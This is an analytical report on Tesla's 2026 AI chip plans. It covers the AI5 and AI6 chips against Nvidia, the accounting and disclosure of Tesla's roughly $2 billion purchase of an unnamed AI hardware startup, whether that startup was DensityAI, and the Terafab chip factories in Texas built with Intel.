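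凤凰网 reported that by July 2026 the industry believed more than 60% of Samsung's 2-nanometer chips worked. AI5 will let Samsung and Tesla find problems with the process before AI6 depends on it entirely. TSMC makes its own version of AI5, so a failure at Taylor would not stop that chip, but the roadmap lists only Samsung for AI6.

### Designing chips or buying them from Nvidia

Musk says AI5 will deliver two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at about 10% of the cost (Lee, 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips*). He has compared a single AI5 with Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 generation of data-center chips, and a pair with its successor, Blackwell. No independent test had confirmed these claims by October 2026, according to 凤凰网.

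The comparison with Hopper is reasonable for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the best-known Hopper processor, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at up to 700 W. To be two to three times as efficient, AI5 would have to reach its expected 2,500 TOPS at roughly 290 to 440 W, which is within its power range. At 800 W, it would be only slightly more efficient than the H100. The H100 also has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, more than twice the highest estimate for AI5, so AI5 is unlikely to match it on large language models.

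Nvidia's Jetson Thor is a more natural alternative for a robot. Nvidia launched this robot computer in August 2025 with 128 GB of memory. It draws 40 to 130 W, and even its maximum is about half of AI5's minimum. Large customers could buy the module for $2,999. Thor is probably much slower than AI5, since its advertised 2,070 trillion operations a second is based on very low-precision numbers and includes calculations skipped because they involve zeros.

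Musk's figure of 10% depends on which Nvidia product he means. Nvidia's data-center processors have sold for around $30,000, and a tenth of that is about the price of a Jetson Thor. Nvidia has kept about three quarters of its revenue after production costs in recent years, so a company that made an identical chip for itself would pay about a quarter of Nvidia's price. To reach 10%, Tesla would have to save the rest through a simpler design and cheaper memory.

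Tesla also has to pay for chip design, however many chips it uses. Taneja gave no figure for AI5's development cost, but suppose a chip generation costs $1 billion to develop and each chip costs $1,000 to make, while Nvidia charges $3,000 for a comparable chip. Tesla would break even at 500,000 chips. If it used only 50,000, development would add $20,000 to the cost of each one. The planned Optimus line in Fremont could use a million chips a year, at one per robot, but only if Tesla can build and sell that many robots.

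Musk's best argument for designing chips is supply. If Tesla bought Nvidia's chips, it would depend on both Nvidia and TSMC, which Nvidia relies on, and would compete with much larger customers. Few customers get two foundries to make the same chip, and Tesla can use Samsung's new plant as well as TSMC only because it owns the design. Musk said in July that Samsung and TSMC were investing tens of billions of dollars in AI computing capacity in Texas and Arizona, according to 황.

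The strongest argument for buying chips is that they are available sooner. Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in November 2026, when AI5 was still months from volume production. Rubin performs 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second (TOPS). If AI6's 80-fold gain includes the same fivefold gain from optimization as AI5's 40-fold gain, its raw speed would be about 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS, less than a third of Rubin's. It might also arrive three years after Rubin. AI6 should be much cheaper and use less power, but Nvidia will also have newer chips by then. Tesla also bears the consequences when its own design is late, whereas a buyer can choose from the chips available.

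Tesla still depends on memory makers even though it designs its own chips. Musk said higher memory and storage prices have doubled the manufacturing cost of AI4, according to EconoTimes. 박 reported that AI servers have begun to use the same low-power memory as robots, and that manufacturers prioritize the more profitable server products. One of those products is a 192 GB module that the Korean company SK Hynix makes for Nvidia's Rubin servers. Tesla is therefore competing with Nvidia for memory.

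## April to July 2026: the purchase of the hardware startup and its terms

### The disclosure in April

Tesla filed its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) on April 23, 2026, the day after Musk and Taneja defended the new spending plan on the earnings call. In the filing's last note to the accounts, a single sentence, Tesla disclosed that it had agreed that month to buy an unnamed "AI hardware company" for "up to $2.00 billion" in common stock and equity awards.

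Common stock is ordinary Tesla shares. Equity awards are promises of shares, usually to employees, that pay out only if the recipients meet certain terms. Tesla made about $1.8 billion of the price subject to "service conditions and/or performance milestones". A service condition requires a person to keep working for Tesla for a set time to receive the shares. The milestones depend on the successful deployment of the acquired company's technology. Tesla did not explain what would count as deployment, or how much of the $1.8 billion depended on milestones, on staff staying, or on both.

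Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition* (2026) reported the disclosure the same day. Tesla had not mentioned the purchase in its shareholder letter or on the earnings call, although it discussed its $2 billion investment in SpaceX at length in the letter. Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in SEC Filing* also covered the deal but did not name the company either. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Tesla acquires AI hardware company amid AI, robotics efforts* (2026).

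The sentence about the deal is on page 27 of the 10-Q, after the notes on Tesla's lawsuits and just before the management discussion. Electrek complained about its position in a 40-page filing, but wrongly said it came after the management discussion. Tesla's accounts ended on March 31 and the agreement dated from April, and companies normally report events after the accounting period in a note at the end of the accounts. The sentence's position is therefore weak evidence that Tesla wanted to hide the deal. Tesla's silence on the call is better evidence, because analysts could have asked about the deal there, and the call was over by the time they could read the 10-Q.

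### The final price

Tesla completed the purchase by the end of June. Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* quoted Tesla's July 10-Q, which gave the price as $1.95 billion, of which $1.73 billion was subject to the conditions. Tesla recorded $222 million as an asset, "a patent and related developed technology". It again named neither the company nor its product. Electrek mentioned market speculation about DensityAI, the startup founded by former Dojo leaders, but Tesla had not confirmed any of it.

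The $222 million matches the unconditional part of the price, about 11% of the total. In a purchase like this, the buyer records the assets at what it paid for them, and only the unconditional part counted as payment for the technology. Tesla could have expected the technology to be worth several times as much and still recorded $222 million, so Electrek read too much into the figure by treating it as the "hard value" Tesla assigned to its purchase.

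The balance sheet in Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter has no separate line for intangible assets such as patents. The $222 million for the patent, less any depreciation, is presumably included in "other non-current assets", which came to $12.6 billion at the end of September.

### An asset, not a business

Tesla accounted for the deal as an asset acquisition, a purchase of technology rather than of a business. Under US accounting rules, a buyer has not acquired a business if substantially all of the value of the acquired assets lies in a single asset or a group of similar ones. Accountants often take "substantially all" to mean about 90%. Tesla probably chose this treatment because of that rule, since it listed only the patent and its related technology.

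A company that buys a business often pays more than the business's separate assets are worth, and it records the difference as goodwill. In an asset acquisition, the buyer records no goodwill and divides the price among the assets it received. It also has to write off unfinished research immediately, unless the research has another use. Tesla recorded "developed technology" on its balance sheet, so it apparently considered the technology complete enough to use, though it had not yet deployed it.

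Tesla would have kept most of the $1.73 billion off its balance sheet even if it had bought a business. Accountants treat a payment that people lose if they quit as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price.

### How the awards become an expense

Suppose Tesla promises an engineer $4 million of shares if she stays for four years. Tesla records an expense of $1 million a year, although it pays no cash. It normally bases this expense on the share price on the day of the grant, so if the price later doubles, the engineer receives shares worth $8 million but Tesla's total expense is still $4 million. If she leaves after three years, before any of the shares are hers, she gets nothing and Tesla reverses the $3 million it has recorded.

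Tesla records no expense for compensation tied to a milestone until it considers the milestone probable. It then records the expense for the time the engineer has already worked and spreads the rest over the time remaining.

The table applies these rules to the whole $1.73 billion. It assumes a period of four years, which is common at technology companies.

| Assumed case, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
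|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only have to stay | 432.5 | 432.5 | 432.5 | 432.5 | 1,730 |
| Staff have to stay and reach a milestone, which becomes probable at the end of year 2 | 0 | 865 | 432.5 | 432.5 | 1,730 |
| Milestone never becomes probable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A shorter period would raise the annual cost. At the end of March, Tesla expected to spread the remaining expense of its other probable performance grants over an average of 3.1 years. Over the same period, the awards would cost $558 million a year.

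If staff only have to stay, the expense comes to about $108 million a quarter, or a seventh of Tesla's pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2026, which Tesla could absorb. In the second case, it would have to record $865 million in a single quarter. That is more than its operating profit for the third quarter, which *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) put at $718 million. Tesla could therefore report a quarterly loss when its accounts first reflect that the technology works.

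Tesla recorded no expense for the performance-based awards in the second quarter because it considered the milestones "improbable". In accounting, this means only that they fell short of "probable", which is defined as likely to happen and which auditors often take to mean a chance of 70% or more. If the whole $1.73 billion depended on a milestone with a 50% chance, Tesla would record nothing, even though it would pay $865 million on average. Electrek called Tesla's assessment the most striking detail of the disclosure and read more into the word, taking it as a near-admission that the bet might fail.

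Tesla applies the same standard to its own targets. At the end of March, it had $106 billion to $120 billion of unrecorded expense for targets in Musk's pay package that it did not consider probable. It also had $1.84 billion of unrecorded expense for other employees' performance grants, and considered the targets probable for only $721 million of that. Its judgment about the startup's milestones was therefore fairly ordinary for Tesla, especially since it came within three months of the agreement.

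The statement also covered only performance-based awards. If some of the staff only have to stay at the company to earn their shares, Tesla would have begun recording an expense for those shares as soon as they started work.

### Dilution

Electrek made dilution, the shrinking of existing shareholders' stakes, one of its main criticisms of the deal.

Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on October 21, according to 苏. At that price, $1.95 billion is about 5 million shares. Tesla had 3.95 billion shares in mid-October, worth about $1.53 trillion, so the purchase dilutes existing shareholders by about 0.13%. If the staff meet none of the conditions, the dilution is about 0.015%.

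The deal is not highly dilutive. The dilution could be larger if Tesla owes a fixed dollar amount and its share price falls before it issues the shares, but even if the price halved, the dilution would rise only to about 0.26%.

Electrek formed a very different impression from the 198 million shares that Tesla added in the first half of 2026, an increase of about 5%. Tesla attributed those shares to "equity incentive awards and acquisitions" together. The startup can account for at most about 5 million of them, even if Tesla issued shares for the full price at closing. Shareholders could reasonably ask about the increase, but nearly all of it must have had another cause.

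Tesla had paid a price similar to the startup's in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, the solar company founded by Musk's cousins, for about $2.1 billion in shares. Electrek overlooked that purchase when it wrote that Tesla's earlier acquisitions had been far smaller. Tesla was worth less than $30 billion at the time, so buying SolarCity increased its share count by about 7%, more than 50 times the dilution from buying the startup.

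Tesla had enough cash to buy the startup, but paying in shares let it keep that cash for its factories and computers. The new employees also gain if Tesla's share price rises. If Tully is right that Tesla's current business justifies only a small part of its share price, existing shareholders should prefer paying in shares, because the sellers accepted them at full market price.

### What the terms suggest

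Electrek called the deal an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff. The terms support this, since nearly nine tenths of the price depends on what happens after the purchase, and Tesla accounts for the performance awards as pay. The $1.73 billion is large even for Tesla, close to the $1.84 billion of unrecorded expense for all its other performance grants, excluding Musk's.

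After the departures from its Dojo team, Tesla had good reason to pay the startup's team to stay. Chips take years to develop, so if the team quit after one year, Tesla would be left with a patent and an unfinished product.

The milestones suggest that the technology was unproven, at least at scale. Buyers and sellers often agree on such terms when they disagree about what a technology is worth. If the founders are sure it will work and Tesla is not, Tesla can offer a high price but pay it only if the technology works.

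But the terms are poor evidence of the technology's quality, because Tesla would want the same protection whether it was buying a strong design two years from production or one that was unlikely to work. The terms also do not show how many people joined Tesla, or how the founders, engineers and any outside investors divided the money. Any outside investors probably received their share from the $222 million, since the awards are for employees.

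Part of the $1.95 billion replaces salaries and share awards that Tesla would have had to offer anyway to hire experienced chip engineers, and nobody offered the owners that much in cash. The sum is therefore not the startup's market value either.

### Whether Tesla had to name the company

US rules do not require a listed company to name every company it buys. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bases several requirements on the size of a deal relative to the buyer, and Tesla is so large that a $2 billion deal falls far below the thresholds. Companies report major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The table compares the main thresholds with the April agreement at its maximum price.

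| What a company has to disclose | Threshold | Tesla's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Completed purchase of assets, including who sold them (Form 8-K) | More than 10% of the buyer's total assets, or $14.4 billion for Tesla | 1.4% |
| Private sale of new shares (Form 8-K) | At least 1% of existing shares, or about 38 million for Tesla | About 0.14% |
| Audited accounts of an acquired business | More than 20% on any of several size tests | About 0.14% of Tesla's market value |
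| Material agreement outside ordinary business, including the parties' names (Form 8-K) | No fixed number | Depends on whether it was material |

Tesla evidently decided that the purchase agreement was not material, meaning that there was no substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Equibles lists no Form 8-K from Tesla between April 22, the day it reported first-quarter results, and July 2. Accounting rules require a buyer to name an acquired business if the purchase is material, but Tesla had classified this purchase as an asset acquisition.

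The deal's size relative to Tesla supports treating it as immaterial, but SEC staff have warned since 1999 that companies cannot judge materiality by percentages alone. Musk had described in-house chips as vital to Tesla's future. If those chips depend on the startup's technology, investors could reasonably consider the deal important at almost any price. Tesla has disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the deal is material.

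Electrek argued that investors have a right to know what they are paying for. Shareholders had no vote on the new shares, although Electrek wrote that Tesla was "essentially asking shareholders to approve" them. Nasdaq, where Tesla is listed, generally requires a vote only when a company increases its share count by 20% or more to make an acquisition, and Tesla's shareholders had already authorized up to 6 billion shares in total.

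Electrek accepted that Tesla might have had legitimate reasons for keeping quiet in April, since the deal might not have been final and competitors could learn from the company's name. The first reason no longer applied once the deal closed. The second is still plausible, because granted patents are public, and a rival that knew the name could look up the patent, work out what Tesla was planning and try to hire the inventors.

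SEC rules require a company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which its directors or executives have a material interest. Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so Tesla's openness about its SpaceX investment is not a fair comparison with the startup purchase. If Musk or another Tesla insider held a significant stake in the startup, the same rule would require Tesla to disclose the connection, at the latest in its annual filings.

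Tesla probably did what the law required, but it could have told shareholders more without helping its competitors. For example, it could have disclosed how long the staff have to stay and how much of the $1.73 billion depends on milestones. To estimate what the purchase will cost them, shareholders need those terms more than they need the company's name.

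## April to September 2026: who the startup might be and how its technology might fit

### What Tesla has disclosed

By the time Tesla closed the purchase, it had described the startup only as an AI hardware company with a patent and related technology. As of early December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have named the startup, and no news outlet appears to have confirmed its identity.

Tesla mentioned only one patent, which is a small clue. The US patent office usually takes about two years to grant a patent, so the inventors probably applied by early 2024, unless they paid for a faster review or Tesla was referring to a pending application. One patent is also a small number for a company that designs whole processors, though many young chip companies rely mainly on trade secrets.

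### The case for DensityAI

On April 28, five days after Tesla disclosed the deal, Electrek's editor-in-chief, Fred Lambert, wrote on X that he suspected Tesla was buying DensityAI, a chip startup. Ganesh Venkataramanan, the former head of Dojo, founded DensityAI with Bill Chang and Ben Floering, two other former Tesla engineers. Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition* (2026) gave the most detailed argument that DensityAI was the target. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, and its article relied on two of Lambert's posts, so the case came essentially from one journalist.

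DensityAI is developing chips, hardware and software for data centers that serve robots, AI agents and cars. Tesla needs such equipment to train the models for FSD and Optimus, and DensityAI's engineers already knew Tesla's software and the faults of the earlier Dojo chips. Basenor also argued that the terms of the deal suited this team, because the engineers had given up Tesla share awards when they left and would get new ones if they stayed and their technology worked.

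The terms are weak evidence that the startup was DensityAI, because a buyer would offer similar terms to the staff of almost any young chip company. The overlap in products is better evidence, but many startups make AI hardware for data centers. DensityAI stood out because of its history with Tesla, but that history also made it the first name a reporter covering Tesla would think of.

### The evidence against DensityAI

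Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, joined DensityAI in July, after Tesla had completed its purchase of the AI hardware startup. Lambert found the move on Sun's LinkedIn profile and reported it in August as a loss for Tesla, although he had suggested in April that Tesla was buying DensityAI. DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) also reported the move. If Tesla had owned DensityAI, Sun would only have changed departments. That is possible, since a subsidiary can keep its old name and an employee might list it as a new employer.

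The September news is much harder to explain away. The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation* cited two people with knowledge of the discussions, who said DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation close to $10 billion. Sina's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026) added that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the round. DensityAI's managers had told investors that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had agreed to buy the company's chips if the chips met certain performance targets.

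A company that Tesla had bought outright three months earlier would probably not be raising venture capital and lining up Amazon as a customer. The price also fits poorly, because Tesla paid only $222 million without conditions. It would be odd for DensityAI's backers to accept their share of that in April if other investors were willing to value the company at $10 billion in September. But valuations of AI startups can rise very quickly, so the talks are stronger evidence than the valuation that DensityAI is not the startup Tesla bought.

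Tesla therefore almost certainly did not buy DensityAI as a whole. It could in theory have bought one patent from DensityAI and hired a few of its people, but Tesla wrote that it had acquired a company. This conclusion depends on the anonymous sources being right that DensityAI was seeking outside investors, but it would hold even if they were wrong about the valuation.

No credible source appears to have named another candidate. In April, Electrek listed only types of company: a chip designer, a maker of AI accelerators, a specialist in packaging or connecting chips, or a company with technology useful for Terafab.

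### What "deployment" might mean

Tesla has not said what it will use the startup's technology for, so any match with a particular Tesla project is inference. The main clue is that some of the payment depends on the technology's "successful deployment". Tesla also wrote of deploying grid batteries, truck chargers and its driving software in its April 10-Q, but it generally "delivers" cars and "ramps" factories. That usage suggests the startup's technology is something Tesla would install at a site or put into service, such as computers in a data center.

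This is only a slight hint, since lawyers may have chosen the word because it covers almost any use. The timing may be a better hint. If the awards run for about four years, as is common, both sides presumably thought Tesla could deploy the technology by around 2030.

### Inference chips

A startup that designs inference chips might have a better way to arrange the calculations, keep data close to the arithmetic units or store a model's weights in fewer bits. Any of these would help with Tesla's shortage of memory and memory bandwidth.

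Suppose a robot runs a model with 50 billion weights, each taking up one byte, and has to read all of them for every decision. At 307 GB/s, the low estimate for AI5, the chip could read the weights about six times a second. Storing each weight in half a byte would double that to about 12 times a second and cut the memory the model needs from 50 GB to 25 GB. Tesla could then use a larger model or buy less memory.

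But Tesla probably needs the least help here, because it has designed inference chips since 2016. The timing is also poor, because Tesla sent AI5 to the foundries in the month it agreed to the purchase. New circuits would have to wait for AI6 or a later chip. If AI6 launches in 2029 or 2030, as forecast in a Chinese account of Tesla's roadmap, deployment would come near the end of a four-year award period or after it. A model-compression method could be used much sooner, but Tesla would be less likely to call its developer a hardware company.

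### Packaging and links between chips

The machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 858 square millimeters of silicon at a time. To build a larger processor, engineers put several chips in one package and connect them with very short, dense wiring. Shorter connections also use less power. Links carrying 10 terabytes of data a second between chips use about 400 watts at 5 picojoules per bit, but 80 watts at 1 picojoule per bit.

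Better packaging could help Tesla connect many inference chips for training, as Musk has proposed, or attach more memory to each chip. Tesla had trouble with both the memory and the surrounding system of the first Dojo.

A packaging or connection method fits fairly well with the little Tesla has disclosed. One patent could cover the central idea, and Tesla could record the method as developed technology before using it in a chip. Tesla would still have to design a chip around the method and find a factory that could assemble the chip, which would explain why it did not yet consider the milestones probable.

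### A training chip for a revived Dojo

Tesla restarted Dojo in January with a focus on AI in space, according to the headline of a DIGITIMES story linked in *Tesla files Megapod trademark in modular AI data center push* (Kuo, 2026). In April, Musk said that work on Dojo3 was under way, and by November a training chip called D3 was on Tesla's roadmap. Tesla agreed to buy the startup about three months after restarting Dojo, whose team it had broken up the previous August.

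Training needs more memory than inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 10 billion weights needs about 160 GB for training, before counting the intermediate results. The finished model could run in 10 GB at one byte per weight. Since AI5 has 96 GB, to train even this fairly small model Tesla would have to divide it among several AI5 chips, which would constantly exchange data.

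A startup with experience in large training chips could help Tesla with both the memory and the connections, and over time make it less dependent on Nvidia. Among the possible uses, Tesla most clearly lacked people for this one, because its Dojo team was gone.

The accounting fits less well, because Tesla recorded the startup's technology as "developed" rather than as unfinished research. The startup could have had a working chip, or a finished component that Tesla planned to build into D3. Tesla may also have wanted the engineers for Dojo and the patent for another purpose.

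The former Dojo engineers at DensityAI may be working on the same memory problem. The Information lists "3D DRAM stacking" among the topics of its article. Stacking memory chips in layers can give a processor much more bandwidth.

### Data center systems and the Megapod

In June 2026, Kuo reported that Tesla had applied to register the name Megapod as a trademark. The application covers modular data center hardware that combines servers, AI processors, networking, power distribution and cooling in a single unit. Tesla filed an "intent-to-use" application, which a company can submit before it has a product to sell. The filing is evidence of a plan but does not show that Tesla had built a Megapod.

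A company can assemble and test such units in a factory while workers prepare the site, instead of fitting out a data center room by room. Tesla has also suggested putting "megapods" of its own chips at Supercharger stations, according to Electrek. The stations already have grid connections large enough for busy hours and do not need all of that capacity at night. If each AI5 chip needs about 1 kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment, a station with 1 megawatt to spare could run about 1,000 chips.

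Putting AI chips at charging stations could relieve a shortage of power and suitable sites for AI computing. It would work better for inference than for training, because connections between charging stations are far slower than those inside a data center. The chips would also have to slow down whenever many drivers were charging, unless Tesla added batteries or a larger grid connection.

Tesla knows power equipment well and already sells batteries to data centers. Electrek reported that SpaceX bought $405 million of Megapacks, Tesla's large grid batteries, in the first half of 2026, and that Tesla was promoting them for smoothing the sharp swings in power use during AI training. Tesla has less experience selling complete AI computers, so a startup could contribute server design, networking or cooling.

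Of the five possible uses, this one best fits what Tesla usually means by "deployment". Tesla could also install a new cooling or networking system within a year or two, without waiting for a new chip. The purchase and the trademark application came within a few months of each other, but this is weak evidence of a connection because Tesla could have designed the Megapod on its own.

### Manufacturing technology for Terafab

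The startup could also have a new way to print, inspect or assemble chips. Tesla had never run a chip fab, and it wrote in the April 10-Q that it was expanding its manufacturing "to include semiconductor fabrication". Electrek noted that Tesla agreed to the purchase in the same month as the Terafab partnership with Intel. A better manufacturing process could eventually help with the chip shortage Musk expects.

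But a manufacturing startup would be little help until Tesla had a plant that could use its technology, and in April Tesla had not started building even the small research plant. "AI hardware company" would also be a strange description for a business that makes factory equipment. Packaging is an exception, since the same company could design a new type of AI processor and develop the process for assembling it.

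Besides the new capacity at Samsung and TSMC, Tesla had a memory allocation from the American manufacturer Micron, according to the summary of the July earnings call in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla said it would make some parts itself where it could not find a suitable partner. It may have bought the startup for the same reason, but that would be as consistent with packaging or cooling technology as with technology for Terafab.

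### The departures and Tesla's need for engineers

Tesla lost a lot of experience when Sun left. Lambert reports that Sun first joined Tesla's Autopilot hardware group when it was assembling the team for AI3, then spent just over two years at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. He returned to Tesla in January 2021 to work on both Dojo and the car computers, and became senior director in April 2025. His work included packaging, power delivery, circuit boards and cooling, which Tesla needs for any new chip. He is now responsible for packaging and system hardware at DensityAI.

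Tesla probably didn't buy the startup to replace Sun, since it agreed to the deal about three months before he changed jobs. The earlier departures from Dojo are a more likely motive. By early 2026, Tesla was trying to restart the project without many of the people who had built it, while its other chip engineers were working weekends to finish AI5.

Tesla still managed to complete AI5 after most of these departures, though later than planned. But the departures suggest that it had too few experienced people to develop a training chip as well. A purchase could bring in a group of engineers who had already worked together, probably faster than Tesla could have hired the same number one by one.

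Tesla did not disclose how many people came with the startup. If 100 employees shared the $1.73 billion in conditional awards equally, each could earn $17.3 million. By comparison, an engineer with 0.1% of DensityAI would have a stake worth $10 million at the valuation reported in September. Large awards may keep the new employees at Tesla, but they don't discourage its existing chip engineers from leaving for a startup and might even annoy them.

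## March to December 2026: the Terafab chip factory

### Two sites in Texas

On Tesla's January 28, 2026 earnings call, Musk warned that chip supply would probably limit the company's growth in three or four years unless Tesla built a very large chip factory. On March 21 he announced the project, Terafab, which Tesla and SpaceX would run jointly (Carlson and Grush, 2026). xAI took part as a unit of SpaceX.

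Musk planned to begin in Austin with an "advanced technology fab" that could make and test any kind of chip, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026). Intel joined the project on April 7. In May, SpaceX named Grimes County, a rural area east of College Station, as a possible site for the much larger production plant.

In early June, the county commissioners voted 4–1 to create a reinvestment zone for the plant (Stanciuc, 2026, *SpaceX wins Texas county approval for Terafab reinvestment zone*). A Texas county must create such a zone before it can reduce a company's property tax. Later that month, the county agreed to waive its share of the tax, and two school districts approved their own tax breaks on July 14 (Leinfelder, 2026, *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant*).

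On July 22, Musk confirmed that Tesla had ordered chipmaking equipment. According to Chen (2026), in *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production*, the orders were for the research plant in Austin, which Tesla also calls Terafab. They are therefore easy to mistake for orders for Grimes County.

Texas announced the Grimes County plant on August 6. SpaceX would invest more than $16.8 billion in a first phase and create 3,000 jobs, and the state would contribute a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

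| | Austin research plant | Grimes County complex |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developing and testing manufacturing processes | Mass production of logic and memory chips, with packaging |
| Builder | Tesla | SpaceX |
| Announced cost | About $3 billion | More than $16.8 billion for the first phase |
| Planned size | A few thousand wafers a month | 100 million square feet |
| Progress by October 2026 | Under construction, most of the initial equipment ordered | Early work on the site |
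| Next goal | A working test chip in May or June 2027 | Volume production in the second half of 2028 |

The progress in the table comes from *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), which reported that Taneja confirmed the equipment orders on Tesla's October 21 earnings call.

### Logic, memory and packaging in one place

Logic chips, such as AI5, do the calculating. Their transistors have to switch very fast, and many layers of metal wiring connect them. DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tall, extremely narrow capacitor. Logic chips and DRAM need different manufacturing processes, so chipmakers normally produce them in separate fabs and send them to a third site for packaging and testing.

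SpaceX and Tesla believe that doing all of this on one campus can shorten the production cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Alex adds that they also plan to make their own photomasks. An engineer who found a fault in a finished package could then have a corrected mask made on the same campus. This would help most with experimental chips. It would save relatively little time on a mature chip that Tesla orders by the million, because shipping wafers between sites takes days, while manufacturing them takes months.

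Making memory would also address the shortage that forced Tesla to cut AI5's memory in October, but it appears to be the least developed part of the plan. Terafab was still exploring partnerships with memory makers in December, according to *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. Intel cannot easily fill the gap, because it stopped making DRAM in 1985.

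### What a terawatt of chips would mean

Musk wants Terafab to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt, or a trillion watts, of electricity. If each chip drew 1 kilowatt, that would be a billion chips a year. The United States generates about half a terawatt on average, so a single year's chips would need about twice the country's supply. SpaceX wants to run many of the chips in orbit on solar power.

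Tesla's robots would need very little of this. Ten million Optimus robots, the eventual annual goal for the Texas robot factory, would draw 8 gigawatts, or less than 1% of a terawatt, if each had one AI5 running at its maximum of 800 watts.

The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that factories able to make a terawatt of chips a year would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Machine Herald (2026). The largest figure SpaceX has given for Grimes County is $119 billion. If cost rises in proportion to output, which is only a rough assumption, $119 billion would buy 9 to 24 gigawatts of annual output. The $16.8 billion first phase would buy 1.3 to 3.4 gigawatts, enough for more than a million robots a year. Terafab could therefore supply Tesla even if it reached only a hundredth of its headline goal.

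### Which parts are commitments

The announced cost has changed several times, partly because the figures cover different things.

| Figure | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| About $3 billion | Austin research plant | Tesla is building it |
| $25 billion | The whole project, in press reports from April | An early estimate, since replaced |
| More than $16.8 billion | First phase in Grimes County | Announced by SpaceX and the state |
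| At least $55 billion | Initial construction in Grimes County, in a May public notice | SpaceX's estimate |
| Up to $119 billion | All four phases | Only if SpaceX builds the later ones |

The April figure appeared in The Next Web's *Intel joins Musk’s Terafab as foundry partner in $25B chip megaproject* (2026), and the May figures in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). The first phase SpaceX has announced is less than a third of the initial construction it described in May. SpaceX might build the rest soon afterward, but it has not publicly committed to a date.

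The 100 million square feet is the floor area of the finished campus. Spread over that area, $16.8 billion would come to $168 per square foot, less than an ordinary office building costs. A chip fab costs far more, so the first phase can cover only a small part of the area.

The state grant also depends on SpaceX meeting performance targets. The school tax breaks are much larger. Strategic Partnerships estimates them at $1.66 billion over eight agreements, but their value would change with the size of the project. Leinfelder reported that SpaceX would still pay half of its school district taxes for day-to-day operations and all of those for bond debt.

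### What Intel contributes

Intel said in April that its ability to design, make and package powerful chips in large numbers would help Terafab reach its terawatt goal, according to eWeek's *Intel to Help Build Elon Musk’s Terafab AI Chip Plant for Robotics* (2026). Intel has two packaging methods that suit large AI processors, EMIB and Foveros, and Electronics360's *Intel joins Tesla’s Terafab project* lists both among Intel's contributions. EMIB connects neighboring chips through a small piece of silicon under their edges, while Foveros stacks chips on top of each other.

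The companies did not explain at first how they would work together. By December, according to 史, Terafab was paying to license 14A, Intel's most advanced manufacturing process, and Intel employees were helping to choose equipment. 界面's *特斯拉与英特尔据报洽谈AI芯片制造合作，Terafab还曾接触台积电和ASML* (2026) reported that Terafab's engineers had begun receiving technical data on 14A. The two teams were also looking for ways to redesign the manufacturing process.

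Terafab had also discussed a license with TSMC. People involved in those talks said TSMC would want to control any joint project, which Musk would be unlikely to accept. They said Intel was more flexible because it was trying to catch up.

The license spares Terafab years of research. A company that licenses a process normally copies one that already works, but Intel has not yet put 14A into production. Intel expects internal trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028. If Terafab makes its first products on 14A in the third quarter of 2028, a team that has never run a fab will reach volume production in the same year as Intel.

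Terafab's team grew from a few dozen to nearly 300 within months, partly by recruiting American employees of TSMC and Intel. SpaceX engineer John Federspiel leads the project overall, and Gary Jiang, a former Intel fab manager, leads Tesla's part. Tesla does most of the outside hiring because SpaceX, as a defense contractor, can sometimes employ only US citizens and permanent residents.

### What is hardest for a newcomer

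Terafab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it shipped 48 in 2025. On SpaceX's October 20 earnings call, an analyst asked Musk whether he had ordered any. He did not answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*).

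Terafab told ASML in the summer that it might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030, 史 reports. That would average 25 a year, or about half the number of EUV machines ASML shipped in 2025 if all of them were EUV. ASML has not included this demand in its production forecasts because people at the company consider the plan too ambitious. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had described Musk as very serious but warned that projects like Terafab push the equipment supply chain to its limits, according to IO+.

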